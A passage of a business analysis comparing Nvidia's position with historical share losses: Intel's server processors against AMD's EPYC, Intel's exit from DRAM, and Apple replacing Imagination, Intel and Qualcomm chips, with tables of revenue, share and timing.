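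The table lists the earliest signs first. The lead times are rough estimates based on how far ahead customers order and how long chips take to make.

| Sign | Likely lead over a fall in revenue | Latest reading | How easily it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models trained on other chips | Several years | Google and Anthropic already train this way | Very easily, because it gives no volumes |
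| Challengers' order books | One to three years | Growing fast, but so are Nvidia's orders | Easily, because customers can cut or duplicate orders |
| Reserved packaging and memory | About a year | Nvidia has about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 | Less easily during a shortage |
| Discounts and credit terms | Up to a year | Payment time up from 45 to 64 days | Easily, because most terms are private |
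| Rental prices | Up to a year, once supply is ample | Rising | Very easily during a shortage |
| Sales to hyperscalers as a part of their capital spending | A few quarters | About 27%, with no clear fall | Least easily, if averaged over a year |
| Customer mix | A few quarters | Hyperscalers down from 69% to 56% | Easily, because other customers are growing faster |
| Gross margin | A few quarters at most | 74.9%, with 71–72% forecast | Very easily while memory prices are rising |

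## How did Intel lose server share, and when did its accounts show it?

Intel is the closest precedent for Nvidia, because it too supplied almost all of one kind of data-centre chip and then lost share for years while its sales grew. In 2017 it made more than 99% of server processors that use x86, the set of basic commands that Intel's chips carry out. AMD has a licence to make x86 chips too, and in June 2017 it launched a competitive server processor, EPYC. Intel's yearly data-centre revenue kept rising until 2020 and didn't fall steeply until 2022, by which time AMD had more than a sixth of the market.

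### The record since 2017

Mercury Research, a firm that counts processor shipments, is the usual source for server share. Its unit shares up to 2023 are from Tom's Hardware's *AMD Comes Roaring Back, Gains Market Share*, and those for 2024 and 2025 are from HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*. AMD's shares are for the fourth quarter unless the table gives another quarter. Intel's figures are for the full year and come from its own results.

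| Year | AMD's share of units | AMD's share of revenue | Intel's data-centre revenue | Intel's operating margin | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.8% | – | $19.1 billion | 44% | AMD launches EPYC |
| 2018 | 3.2% | – | $23.0 billion | 50% | Intel delays its 10 nm process again; Amazon releases Graviton |
| 2019 | 4.5% | – | $23.5 billion | 44% | AMD's second EPYC, made by TSMC |
| 2020 | 7.1% | – | $26.1 billion | 40% | Pandemic demand; Intel delays its 7 nm process |
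| 2021 | 10.7% | 14.4% | $25.8 billion (new basis: $22.7 billion) | 37% (new basis) | Intel's first 10 nm chips for mainstream servers |
| 2022 | 17.6% | 27.8% (Q3) | $19.2 billion | 12% | Intel's next server chip slips to 2023 |
| 2023 | 23.3% (Q3) | 29.4% (Q3) | $15.5 billion | –3% | Buyers move spending to AI chips |
| 2024 | 25.7% | 36.4% | $16.1 billion (new basis) | 9% | Intel's Xeon 6 |
| 2025 | 28.8% | 41.3% | $16.9 billion | 20% | Processor shortages begin |
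| 2026 | 35.5% (Q3) | 46.2% (Q1) | $7.3 billion in Q3 alone | – | Demand from AI agents |

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of making the product, research, sales and administration. AMD's average price was below Intel's until after its second-generation EPYC came out in 2019, according to SemiAnalysis' *2023 Datacenter Outlook AMD and Intel*, so AMD's revenue share was probably smaller than its unit share at first.

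Intel changed what it counted in its data-centre business three times, so its figures are comparable only within 2017–2021, 2021–2023 and 2024–2025. In 2022 it moved chips for network equipment out and programmable chips in. In 2024 it made its factories a separate business that charges the product groups for making their chips, and in 2025 it moved the networking chips back in. The 2024 change makes recent data-centre margins look better than earlier ones. In 2025 Intel reported operating income of $3.4 billion for data centres and a loss of $10.3 billion for the factories, which make chips for PCs as well as servers.

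### How long each step took

| Step | When | Time since the first EPYC |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's yearly margin starts to fall | 2019 | About 2 years |
| AMD's chips are clearly ahead | August 2019 | 2 years |
| AMD passes 5% of units | Early 2020 | 2½ years |
| AMD passes 10% of units | Third quarter of 2021 | 4 years |
| Intel's yearly revenue first slips, by 1% | 2021 | About 4 years |
| Intel's yearly revenue falls by 15% | 2022 | About 5 years |

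Intel's margin fell before its revenue did, but the cause was hard to identify at the time because Intel was also spending heavily to get a troubled manufacturing process working, which would have hurt profits with or without AMD. Competition also played a part. In February 2020 Intel introduced a 28-core server chip, the Xeon Gold 6258R, at a list price of $3,950. Its nearest equivalent, which could also work in larger machines, had a list price of $10,009. Large customers never paid list prices, so the real cut was smaller than the 60% gap between them, but companies don't usually make such cuts on products that have no rival.

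Intel's data-centre revenue still rose in 2020, because the pandemic sent people and businesses online and cloud companies rushed to add servers. In the first half of the year, it was 43% higher than a year earlier. Full-year data-centre revenue was a record, $3.1 billion higher than in 2018, but operating income from that business was $0.9 billion lower. Across the whole company, revenue rose 8% from 2019 while net income fell slightly to $20.9 billion, according to Intel's annual report.

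If Intel had kept the 99.2% share of server units it had at the end of 2017, its 2020 revenue would have been about $1.8 billion higher, assuming that AMD's buyers would have paid Intel's average price. This shortfall was easy to miss because Intel's data-centre revenue had grown by $7 billion since 2017.

Intel's quarterly figures showed an earlier sign of the loss, which then seemed to disappear. Data-centre revenue fell 16% in the last quarter of 2020, according to Intel (2021), and about 20% in the next. CRN's *AMD's Q1 Server Gain Against Intel Was Largest Since 2006* linked the second fall to AMD's growth. But that fall was measured against the first months of the pandemic boom, and cloud companies were still installing what they had bought. By the end of 2021 Intel's data-centre revenue was up 20% on the year. For about six months, this recovery seemed to confirm that the fall had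 been a pause in cloud spending.

In 2022 Intel's data-centre revenue fell by $3.5 billion and AMD's rose by $2.3 billion, about two-thirds as much. The next year Intel's fell by almost another $4 billion, while AMD's rose by only about $0.5 billion. Most of that second fall came from customers buying fewer server processors, partly because they were spending on Nvidia's GPUs instead. So Intel's accounts looked worst when the market shrank, some time after Intel had lost much of its share.

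Operating income fell by $6.1 billion in 2022, nearly twice as much as sales, because factories cost much the same to run when they are half empty and Intel was also spending more on new manufacturing processes and chips.

### Why AMD's chips pulled ahead

Intel had led the world in manufacturing for decades. Each new process prints smaller transistors, so a chip can hold more of them and use less electricity for the same work. Intel planned to follow its 14-nanometre process with a 10-nanometre one around 2016, but too many of the chips came out faulty. It didn't release 10-nanometre chips for mainstream servers until April 2021. In July 2020 Intel said the process after 10-nanometre was late too, about a year behind its target.

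AMD had sold its factories in 2009, so it could choose the manufacturer with the best process. It used TSMC's 7 nm process, roughly equal to Intel's 10 nm, for its second-generation EPYC server chips, released in August 2019. They had up to 64 cores, compared with a maximum of 28 in Intel's mainstream server chips.

The other advantage was the way AMD divided up its processors. Intel put all the cores of a server chip on one large piece of silicon. AMD used several small dies in one package, now usually called chiplets. Faults land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model,

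share of dies without a fault = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of faults per square centimetre and A is the die's area. With 0.2 faults per square centimetre, 30% of dies of 600 square millimetres have no fault, compared with 86% of dies of 75 square millimetres. A processor with 600 square millimetres of working silicon therefore uses about 2,000 square millimetres of wafer as one die and about 700 as eight small ones. The real difference is smaller, since Intel could switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. But the small dies let AMD use a new and expensive process before its fault rate had come down. The second EPYC had up to eight of them, plus a central die on a cheaper, older process that handled memory and connections.

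### Why customers still took years

AMD's EPYC chips ran the same programs as Intel's, so customers had to rewrite almost no software. Even so, AMD had only 5.1% of server units in early 2020, more than two and a half years after EPYC's launch.

Server buyers test carefully, because a fault can stop a bank or a website. They test the processor, then complete machines from a server maker, then their own programs, and then a small number of live systems. Cloud companies also normally can't move a customer's running program from an Intel server to an AMD one without restarting it, so they had to build separate pools of AMD machines and persuade customers to use them. Amazon began renting AMD-based servers in November 2018, about 17 months after the launch, for 10% less than the Intel versions.

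AMD also had to regain customers' trust. It had neglected its previous server line, and a company that builds its systems around a processor wants to know that it will have a successor. The second and third EPYCs arrived roughly on time, in 2019 and 2021, while Intel's chips were repeatedly delayed. AMD's share then rose from 11.6% to 17.5% in two quarters of 2022. Intel's next server chip, once planned for 2021, reached the market in January 2023.

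Estimates of how fast Intel lost server share depend on the counting method. Mercury counts every x86 server-class processor, including those in storage and network equipment, whereas AMD preferred to measure its share of ordinary servers. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Sets All-Time CPU Market Share Record* gives a series based on another method, which puts Intel's share at 76% in the last quarter of 2021, compared with 89% in Mercury's count.

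Mercury put AMD at 34.5% of server units in the second quarter of 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*. Intel counts the processors it sells for storage and networking as server chips, but AMD doesn't. With the same definition for both, AMD would have had 46.4%. That 11.9-point difference is as large as the change in share from several years of competition.

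### The processors Mercury's count leaves out

Amazon introduced its first Graviton processor in November 2018. The subsidiary that designs Trainium also designed Graviton, using the instruction set of Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs. Programs compiled for x86 don't run directly on Arm chips, but engineers can usually convert them by recompiling their source code.

The first Graviton was slow and suited only light work. The second, which customers could rent from 2020, had 64 cores, and Amazon advertised up to 40% better performance for the price than its comparable x86 servers. Amazon moved its own services to Graviton and priced the chips to attract customers. In December 2024 it said that Graviton made up more than half of the processor capacity it had added over the previous two years. Microsoft and Google have followed with Arm processors called Cobalt and Axion.

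Mercury's x86 server share excludes Arm chips such as Amazon's Graviton, just as Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs excludes Google's TPUs. If Arm chips made up a fifth of all new server processors, Intel's 64.5% of x86 units in the third quarter of 2026 would be 52% of the total. When Amazon installs a Graviton server instead of one with an Intel processor, the only effect on Intel's accounts is that the sale is missing from its revenue.

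Figures for Arm's share of the server market can mislead in the other direction. Arm servers took more than 45% of server revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*), and Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) of IDC put all non-x86 servers at 44.8% of the $166.3 billion in server revenue in the second quarter. But Nvidia's racks contain Nvidia's own Arm processors, so counting revenue this way can credit Arm with a rack that costs millions of dollars, mostly for GPUs. It is a poor measure of how many Intel processors Arm chips have replaced.

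### Record growth, shrinking share

In 2026 Intel's accounts again look strong while it loses server share. Its data-centre revenue rose 78% in the third quarter to $7.3 billion, the strongest growth in 15 years (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). Two weeks later Mercury reported that AMD's share of server units had reached 35.5% (Lilly, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*, 2026).

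Intel's server processor shipments grew even as its share fell, because the whole market grew. Mercury found that total shipments were up 20% on the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. Intel's share of them fell from about 72% to 64.5%, so its shipments rose by only about 7%, while AMD's rose by about 50%. Nearly all of Intel's revenue growth therefore came from more revenue per processor, or from other products in the same business. This looks like a shortage, since the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said Intel's "immediate priority" was to find more supply, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*.

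AI is the cause here too, because AI agents, which run programs and search files as they work, need ordinary processors as well as accelerators. Kovar reports that AMD's server processor sales more than doubled, both to cloud companies and to other businesses, and that cloud companies bought many of the processors to run agents. AMD's fourth-quarter revenue forecast would put it ahead of Intel for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*.

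### AMD had done it before

In April 2003 AMD launched Opteron, a server chip that ran existing x86 software at full speed and could also run 64-bit programs, which can use far more memory than 32-bit ones. Opteron also connected directly to its memory, which made it faster on many server jobs. Intel had based its 64-bit plans on Itanium, a chip with a different instruction set that ran old programs badly. Intel released x86-compatible 64-bit chips in 2004, but they ran hot and did less work per unit of electricity than Opteron.

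AMD reached roughly a quarter of x86 server units in 2006. Intel's accounts showed the damage sooner than they did in the EPYC years, because the two companies were cutting prices, Intel also faced stronger competition in PC processors, and the market wasn't growing fast enough to hide the loss. Intel's total revenue fell 9% that year and its net income fell 42%, about three years after AMD launched Opteron.

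Intel then won the business back with better chips. In June 2006 it released server processors with a new, more efficient design, and moved to four cores by the end of the year. AMD's four-core Opteron came out late, in 2007, and a fault held back shipments for months. In 2009 Intel copied Opteron's direct connection to memory. AMD's later designs fell further behind, and its share of server units was below 1% by 2017.

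The x86 instruction set made it easy for customers to switch to Opteron, and it also let them switch back without wasting any money spent on the move.

### Paying customers not to leave

Intel defended its share with rebates as well as better chips. From 2002 to 2007, according to the European Commission, it gave large computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their x86 processors from it. HP, for example, had to buy at least 95% of the x86 processors for its business desktops from Intel.

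A rebate like this can shut out a rival that charges less. Suppose a computer maker needs 1,000 processors at $100 each, and Intel takes $10 off every one if at least 95% come from Intel. The full order costs $90,000. If the buyer takes 200 from AMD, it loses the rebate on the other 800, which then cost $80,000. AMD therefore has to charge no more than $50 each for its 200 to match Intel's 10% discount. In one case the Commission cited, AMD offered a manufacturer a million free processors. The manufacturer took only 160,000, because accepting them all would have cost it more in lost Intel rebates.

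Arrangements like these also distort the accounts of the company that receives the money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Intel's payments to Dell for using only Intel chips made up 38% of Dell's operating income in its 2006 financial year and 76% in the first quarter of its 2007 financial year. Dell had not told investors about the payments. When Dell began selling machines with AMD chips in 2006, Intel cut the payments and Dell's profit fell. Dell paid $100 million in 2010 to settle the case.

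The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009, and six months later Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle their private disputes. The European case then went through the courts for 16 years:

- The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the fine in 2014.
- The Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, because the lower court hadn't properly examined whether the rebates could have shut out an equally efficient rival.
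- In 2022 the General Court found the Commission's analysis of the rebates faulty and annulled the fine. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2024.
- In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for a narrower offence, paying HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay or limit products with AMD chips. The General Court reduced it to about €237 million in December 2025.

Intel recovered its first fine in 2022 and received $560 million in interest on it in 2024, about twice what remains of the second fine.

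The antitrust case against Intel did not raise AMD's share. Opteron was already in decline by the time of the first fine, and when EPYC passed a quarter of the market, the courts were still hearing arguments about sales from the early 2000s. Regulators are now examining Nvidia's deals with its customers. If Intel's case is any guide, customers' buying decisions will determine Nvidia's market share long before the courts rule.

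### How far the comparison holds

Customers could switch from Intel to AMD with very little change to their software, yet AMD still took four years to pass 10% of the server market. Nvidia's share should therefore fall more slowly, since customers have to adapt their programs to use TPUs or Trainium. But Amazon moved much of its work to its own Graviton chips even though they also needed new software, and Nvidia's largest customers could do the same with their own chips. Nvidia would also find it harder to win back lost business than Intel did after Opteron, because customers would have to adapt their programs again.

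Servers also last for years, and buyers replace only part of their fleet at a time, so a change of supplier shows up slowly. It shows up much sooner in AI companies' fleets because they grow so fast.

The comparison between Intel and Nvidia is weakest on manufacturing. Intel fell behind because of its factories, and AMD overtook it by using TSMC. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all use TSMC, so none of them can expect a manufacturing lead like the one AMD had over Intel between 2019 and 2021. Nvidia also has no factories that could sit half empty, though its $390 billion of supply commitments could do similar damage.

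At the end of 2021 AMD had 14.4% of server processor revenue but 10.7% of units, which implies that its average server processor cost about 40% more than Intel's. By the end of 2025 the gap was around 75%. Intel's share of revenue therefore fell faster than its share of units. Nvidia's rivals, by contrast, sell cheaper chips than Nvidia does, so an investor who watches only revenue will see less of Nvidia's loss of share than Intel's investors did of Intel's.

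Market growth has the biggest effect on when a loss of share shows up in a supplier's accounts. Intel's data-centre revenue rose about 11% a year between 2017 and 2020, and in a market growing at that rate a supplier can lose roughly a tenth of its share in a year before its revenue falls. In a market growing by 75%, the rate Nvidia forecasts for its own sales, it can lose about two-fifths. Intel's worst years were 2022 and 2023, when customers bought fewer server processors just as AMD was gaining share fastest. Nvidia would face a similar situation if AI spending paused while rivals were gaining share. The pause would reduce its rivals' sales too, so it would be hard to tell at first how much of Nvidia's fall in revenue was due to lost share.

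## What do memory chips and Apple's suppliers show about hidden losses?

Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, long before its server share began to fall, Intel lost nearly all of its business in DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data and programs a computer is working on. Its revenue kept setting records because its microprocessors were selling so well. Apple's suppliers, by contrast, kept selling to Apple while it spent years designing replacements, then lost the business within a few product generations.

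### Intel's share of DRAM

Intel put its first DRAM on sale in 1970, and such chips soon replaced magnetic cores as computer memory. Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from 83% in 1974 to 1.3% in 1984, according to findvalue23's *History*, an investment newsletter. For 1984, *Intel's Fall From Grace*, by the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt, gives 2–3%, and an article from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, gives 4–5%.

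The 83% covers only DRAM, which was one part of the semiconductor memory market. Dataquest (1977), a market research firm, estimated that the whole market was worth $753 million in 1977.

American companies were the first to take share from Intel. By the end of the 1970s about a dozen companies made memory chips, and the lead changed hands with each new generation. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel with Gordon Moore in the 1980s, describes this in a passage of his memoir that Commoncog reprints.

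Japanese companies then won through better manufacturing, as Lécuyer describes in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (2019). Intel's strategy was to be first with a new chip, charge a high price and move on when others copied it, so it had paid little attention to manufacturing efficiency. In the 1970s only 10–20% of the chips on its wafers usually worked, and its machines ran about a fifth of the time.

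A low yield raises the cost of every good chip. Suppose a wafer costs $1,000 to process and has room for 200 chips. At a yield of 50%, each good chip costs $10, and at 90% it costs $5.56. A manufacturer with the higher yield can sell the chip for $8 at a profit, while its rival would lose money at that price.

Intel doubled its yields to about 50% by mid-1984, but the engineers it began sending to second-tier Japanese manufacturers in late 1983 found yields of around 90%. That comparison probably overstates the gap, because Intel was looking for companies to make its oldest products, which are usually the easiest to make. For similar chips, yields in 1986 averaged about 75% in Japan and 60% in the United States. If a wafer cost the same in both countries, an American chip would have cost 25% more.

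Japanese companies could also increase production faster. When demand surged in 1980, 1983 and early 1984, American manufacturers couldn't fill all their orders, and in 1980 Intel sent some of its DRAM customers to Japanese suppliers. Nvidia has reduced its risk of losing customers this way by reserving most of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity.

Intel's managers had warnings that its investors didn't. IBM, which both made and bought chips, told Moore in 1980 that Intel's yields were far below IBM's. The manager of Intel's Tokyo sales office sent home similar reports about Japanese factories. "Nobody believed him, including me," the head of component production later said. Google is in a similar position to IBM's, since it buys Nvidia's GPUs and can compare them with its own chips.

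### Record sales while DRAM shrank

The table combines figures from Intel's annual reports with Lécuyer's history. Some of the amounts come from the growth rates that Intel published.

| Year | Revenue | Change | Net income | What happened in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $663 million | +65% | $78 million | Industry-wide shortage of chips |
| 1980 | $855 million | +29% | about $97 million | Intel sends DRAM customers to Japanese suppliers |
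| 1981 | about $789 million | –8% | about $27 million | Memory revenue falls by more than $100 million |
| 1982 | $900 million | +14% | $30 million | Intel launches a new DRAM |
| 1983 | about $1.1 billion | +25% | about $116 million | Intel can't meet demand |
| 1984 | $1.6 billion | +45% | about $198 million | DRAM is down to 5% of sales |
| 1985 | about $1.4 billion | –16% | almost zero | Intel announces that it is leaving DRAM |
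| 1986 | about $1.3 billion | –7% | –$173 million | Other memory chips earn little or nothing |
| 1987 | about $1.9 billion | +51% | $248 million | Microprocessors lead the recovery |

DRAM made up 5% of Intel's sales in 1984, or about $80 million. Intel's total revenue grew by about $500 million that year, so it could have lost the whole DRAM business and still grown by more than a third.

Memory clearly hurt Intel's total revenue in only one year, 1981. Total revenue fell by less than $70 million while memory revenue fell by more than $100 million, so revenue from Intel's other products must have grown by over $30 million. Intel blamed industry overcapacity, which had indeed pushed prices down, but overcapacity hurts the manufacturer with the highest costs most. Two years later, total revenue was growing by 25% again, and the weakness in memory was again hard to see.

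Even a separate figure for memory would have hidden much of Intel's loss in DRAM, because it would have included EPROMs, chips that keep their contents when the power goes off. EPROMs were Intel's most profitable products. In its 1982 report Intel still described itself as the world's largest supplier of semiconductor memories, although by most accounts its share of DRAM was already tiny.

Nvidia's accounts could hide a loss in a similar way. The company groups GPUs, CPUs, networking and the Groq chips under data centres, so growth in one can offset a loss in another. In the quarter to July 2025, for example, growth in networking outweighed the 1% fall in compute revenue that followed the H20 ban.

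### How the factories left DRAM first

Intel's accountants and production planners divided factory space according to how much profit each product earned per wafer. In an invented example, a factory can process 1,000 wafers a week and earns $400 after costs on each wafer of DRAM and $2,000 on each wafer of microprocessors. If the planners switch 100 wafers a week from DRAM to microprocessors, the company earns $160,000 more each week and makes fewer DRAMs.

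Each switch also makes the next one more likely. A factory that makes fewer DRAMs gets less practice and spreads its fixed costs over fewer chips, so the profit per DRAM wafer falls further and planners take more wafers away from DRAMs. Intel's share of the DRAM market shrinks each time while its gross margin rises, so investors who took the margin as a sign of competitive strength would have been misled.

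The management scholar Robert Burgelman, who studied the exit, argued that middle managers had in effect taken Intel out of DRAM in this way during 1983 and 1984, and that Moore and Grove only confirmed it. According to *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, which builds a computer simulation from his theory, Burgelman also thought the rule had kept Intel from spending more on a failing business. The rule worked because Intel could convert its factories from DRAM to EPROMs or microprocessors fairly easily. Burgelman acknowledged that Intel might simply have been lucky to have a better product ready.

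Nvidia has a similar choice, because it has to divide scarce memory and packaging among its products. If it gives them to the racks that earn the most, it will leave cheaper inference to other suppliers while its margin still looks healthy. Nvidia doesn't publish how it decides.

### When did Intel decide to leave?

Lécuyer writes that Moore and Grove decided in November 1984 not to put a newly designed one-megabit DRAM into production, and announced Intel's exit from DRAMs about a year later. Grove's memoir places the decisive conversation with Moore in the middle of 1985. Either way, customers and investors learned of the exit well after Intel had moved most of its wafers to other products.

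The executives were slow partly because they thought of Intel as a memory company. According to *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*, DRAM had been a minor product for about five years by then, but the company still believed it needed DRAM for its technology and market position. The earliest hints that it should leave the DRAM business came from managers returning from Japan, who felt that people there had treated them with derision (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1996).

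Intel might not have done better by leaving the DRAM business earlier. Burgelman argued that the delay kept Intel from changing too fast, since new businesses can use up a company's money before they earn any. His argument is hard to test with one company, and Intel also spent those years designing DRAMs that it would never sell in volume.

### What the exit cost

Intel closed eight factories in 1985 and 1986 and laid off nearly 5,000 people, more than a fifth of its workforce. In 1986 it lost $173 million. DRAM made up 5% of Intel's sales, so leaving it can't explain a 22% fall in revenue over two years, though popular histories often attribute the closures, layoffs and loss to that exit.

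Most of the damage to Intel came from its EPROM and microprocessor businesses. From late 1984, Japanese manufacturers cut EPROM prices by 90% in nine months, and the price of Intel's most advanced EPROM fell from $30 to about $3, less than it cost to make. A Hitachi sales office instructed staff in a flyer to quote 10% below Intel and to go down another 10% if Intel responded. The personal computer market shrank at the same time, and some microprocessor customers bought from companies that Intel had licensed to make its designs.

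Intel matched the EPROM prices and kept its customers. It gained EPROM market share in both 1985 and 1986, which it called "an expensive but necessary victory". Judged by market share, Intel was succeeding in EPROMs, but the business earned almost nothing.

Intel's losses in DRAM should have worried investors more than DRAM's small share of revenue suggested, because the same manufacturing weakness made Intel vulnerable in EPROMs, which supplied much of its profit. Investors in Nvidia could make a similar mistake about jobs that earn Nvidia little, such as ranking posts on Facebook. If a custom chip wins there because it is cheaper to run, its designer may be able to use the same advantage on larger jobs later.

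The slump also showed that orders can be misleading during a shortage. Customers stockpiled Intel chips in early 1984 because they were hard to get. When growth slowed near the end of the year, customers found they had too many and stopped buying. Cancellations were heaviest in microprocessors, Intel's fastest-growing product. Intel's quarterly earnings per share halved from a year earlier, although its annual revenue and profit were records.

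### Apple and Imagination Technologies

Apple designs much of what goes into its products and hires other companies to make it. Over about 15 years it has replaced a graphics chip designer, a processor maker and a modem maker with its own teams.

Imagination Technologies, a British company, designed the iPhone's graphics processors but didn't make chips. Apple paid it licence fees and a royalty on each device. These payments came to £60.7 million in the year to April 2016, about half of Imagination's revenue. Apple had been a licensee and a shareholder since at least 2008, according to MacRumors' *Imagination Tech Shares Plunge as Apple Ends Deal With British Firm* (2017).

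On 3 April 2017 Imagination Technologies announced that Apple would stop using Imagination's designs in new products within 15 months to two years (*Discussions with Apple regarding license agreement*, 2017). Imagination's shares fell by more than 70% that day, to 76 pence, about a tenth of their 2012 peak (Sandle, *Imagination Tech shares plunge as Apple abandons the firm*, 2017).

Imagination's sales to Apple had shown no sign of this. The company expected Apple's payments to rise to about £65 million in the year just ending. Royalties cost almost nothing to collect, so nearly all of this was profit. According to Sharecast's *Apple pulls plug on Imagination Technologies, sparking patent tension*, Imagination expected at least £60 million of profit from Apple in 2019, when analysts were forecasting £39 million for the whole company. Without Apple, that forecast became a loss of about £21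 million. The share price fell at once because investors had been valuing years of future payments, most of which they no longer expected.

People who followed graphics chips were less surprised. Yoshida wrote in *Can Imagination survive without Apple?* (2017) that they had noticed Apple hiring many graphics engineers and tended to see the break as inevitable. Six months earlier, the chip analyst David Kanter had argued that Apple had been designing parts of the iPhone's graphics processor since 2014.

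Imagination doubted that Apple could design a graphics processor from scratch without infringing its patents, but Apple introduced an iPhone with one it had designed itself that September. By then Imagination had put itself up for sale (Reuters' *Battle With Apple Pushes Imagination Technologies to Put Itself on Auction Block*, 2017). The investment firm Canyon Bridge bought it for £550 million and took it off the stock market in November 2017. Apple's notice period still hadn't ended, so Imagination's public shareholders never saw a year's accounts without the Apple royalties. Apple signed a new licence with Imagination in 2020, which suggests some of the patents still mattered.

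### Apple and Intel's Mac processors

Apple bought P.A. Semi, a chip design company, in 2008 and began using processors of its own design in its products in 2010. In June 2020 it told developers that it would move the Mac from Intel's processors to its own. It sold the first Macs with its own processors that November and finished the switch in 2023.

Bloomberg estimated in 2018 that Apple accounted for about 5% of Intel's revenue. In April of that year, it reported that Apple planned to drop Intel starting in 2020, and Intel's shares fell about 6% in a day. They hardly moved when Apple confirmed the plan two years later.

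The loss of Apple was almost invisible in Intel's total revenue. Intel reported record revenue of $77.9 billion in 2020. If Apple accounted for 5% of that, its purchases were worth $3.9 billion. Intel's revenue grew by about $5.8 billion that year because people were buying computers to work and study at home. It rose slightly again in 2021, when Apple was already selling millions of Macs with its own chips. It fell by about a fifth in 2022, when the PC boom ended and AMD was taking server sales quickly. Apple's departure contributed but was far too small to explain the fall.

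### Apple and Qualcomm's modems

Qualcomm has supplied most of the iPhone's modems, the chips that connect a phone to the mobile network. Apple also began using Intel's modems in 2016, sued Qualcomm over its patent fees in 2017 and settled in 2019. A few months later it bought Intel's smartphone modem business for $1 billion. Apple's first modem, the C1, appeared in the iPhone 16e in February 2025, more than five years after the purchase.

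The bank UBS estimated that about a sixth of Qualcomm's revenue in its 2022 financial year came from selling chips to Apple. Investors learned in stages that these sales were at risk. Qualcomm's shares fell about 7% in December 2020, after Apple's chip chief told employees that Apple was developing its own modem.

In 2021 Qualcomm told investors to assume that it would supply only a fifth of the modems for the iPhones due in 2023. Apple's own modem wasn't ready, and in 2023 Apple extended its agreement with Qualcomm to cover phones launched through 2026. Qualcomm correctly predicted that it would lose the business but was wrong about the date by at least two years. Custom AI chips are often delayed too, as Microsoft's Maia was.

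Qualcomm's accounts for the financial year to September 2026 are the first in which the loss could be large. Its handset chip revenue fell 13% to $24.1 billion, and fell 26% in the last quarter, according to 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026). Total revenue fell only 3%, to $43.1 billion, because sales of chips for cars grew 52% and sales for other connected devices grew 8%. Together these added about $2.6 billion, offsetting around 70% of the fall in handsets.

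Apple's part in that fall is unclear, because Qualcomm doesn't publish its modem sales to Apple. Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time* attributes the year's decline to the slump in the smartphone market. A slump and the loss of a customer both reduce handset revenue, so an outsider can't separate their effects using these figures.

Apple renewed its patent licence with Qualcomm in 2026, so it will keep paying Qualcomm even for phones that use Apple's own modems. Qualcomm's licensing revenue was flat at $5.6 billion. Qualcomm is also seeking new customers in AI. It has agreed to work with Amazon on several generations of data-centre products and aims for $5 billion of data-centre revenue in its 2027 financial year.

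### How the loss reached the accounts

| Supplier | Apple's part of its revenue | Apple's own work before the change | Largest one-day fall in shares | Effect on total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | About half | At least three years | More than 70%, on the announcement | Not visible before the company left the stock market |
| Intel (Mac processors) | About 5% | 12 years | About 6%, on a press report two years before the announcement | No fall until 2022, mostly for other reasons |
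| Qualcomm (modems) | About a sixth | More than five years | About 7%, four years before Apple's first modem | Down 3% in the 2026 financial year, partly because of the smartphone slump |

The three share-price falls followed news about Apple's replacement plans. Qualcomm's shares had fallen more the day after Apple sued it in 2017, but that dispute was about patent fees.

Apple's purchases from a supplier fall in steps because each device needs only one part of each kind. A phone has one modem, which Apple chooses when it designs the model, and that choice may apply to tens of millions of phones. Until the new model goes on sale, the old supplier's orders look normal, and its revenue may even grow with Apple's.

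The step is clearest when a large customer makes the whole change at once, as with Imagination. Apple replaced Intel over almost three years and has been replacing Qualcomm one model at a time, so their losses have come in several smaller steps. Investors still learned about the threat on particular days, often from a news report. The size of their reaction depended mainly on how much of the supplier's profit came from Apple.

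### Why hyperscalers behave differently

Apple needs one processor for each Mac, so each of its own that it uses replaces one from Intel. A hyperscaler in a shortage wants more computing power than it can get, and it can run its own chips alongside Nvidia GPUs. Google and Amazon have therefore been able to use many more of their own chips while also buying more from Nvidia.

Large cloud companies can also change suppliers in smaller amounts. They can fill one building with TPUs and the next with Vera Rubin racks, and send each job to the chips that suit it. Choosing chips for a site is a single large decision, much like choosing a supplier for a new iPhone model, but a large cloud company opens many sites a year, so the overall change looks gradual.

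Nvidia depends less on any one hyperscaler than Imagination did on Apple. If the $60.1 billion that hyperscalers spent with Nvidia in the quarter to October came equally from the five largest, each would account for about $12 billion, or 10% of Nvidia's revenue. The real shares are certainly unequal, but losing an average one would reduce Nvidia's quarterly revenue by less than the $19.6 billion it grew in that quarter.

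Investors also know more about these customers' plans than Imagination's shareholders knew about Apple's. Google, Amazon and Microsoft announce their chips, partly because they want to rent them out. Investors may still be surprised by how many GPUs the chips replace. In November 2025, when The Information reported that Meta was discussing a large purchase of TPUs, Nvidia's shares fell by about 3% in a day, far less than Imagination's had fallen.

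However, the difference between Apple and the hyperscalers depends on growth. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a hyperscaler's need for computing power doubles in the second year and then stops growing, while its own chip programme keeps expanding.

| Year | Computing power bought | From its own chips | From Nvidia | Change in Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | |
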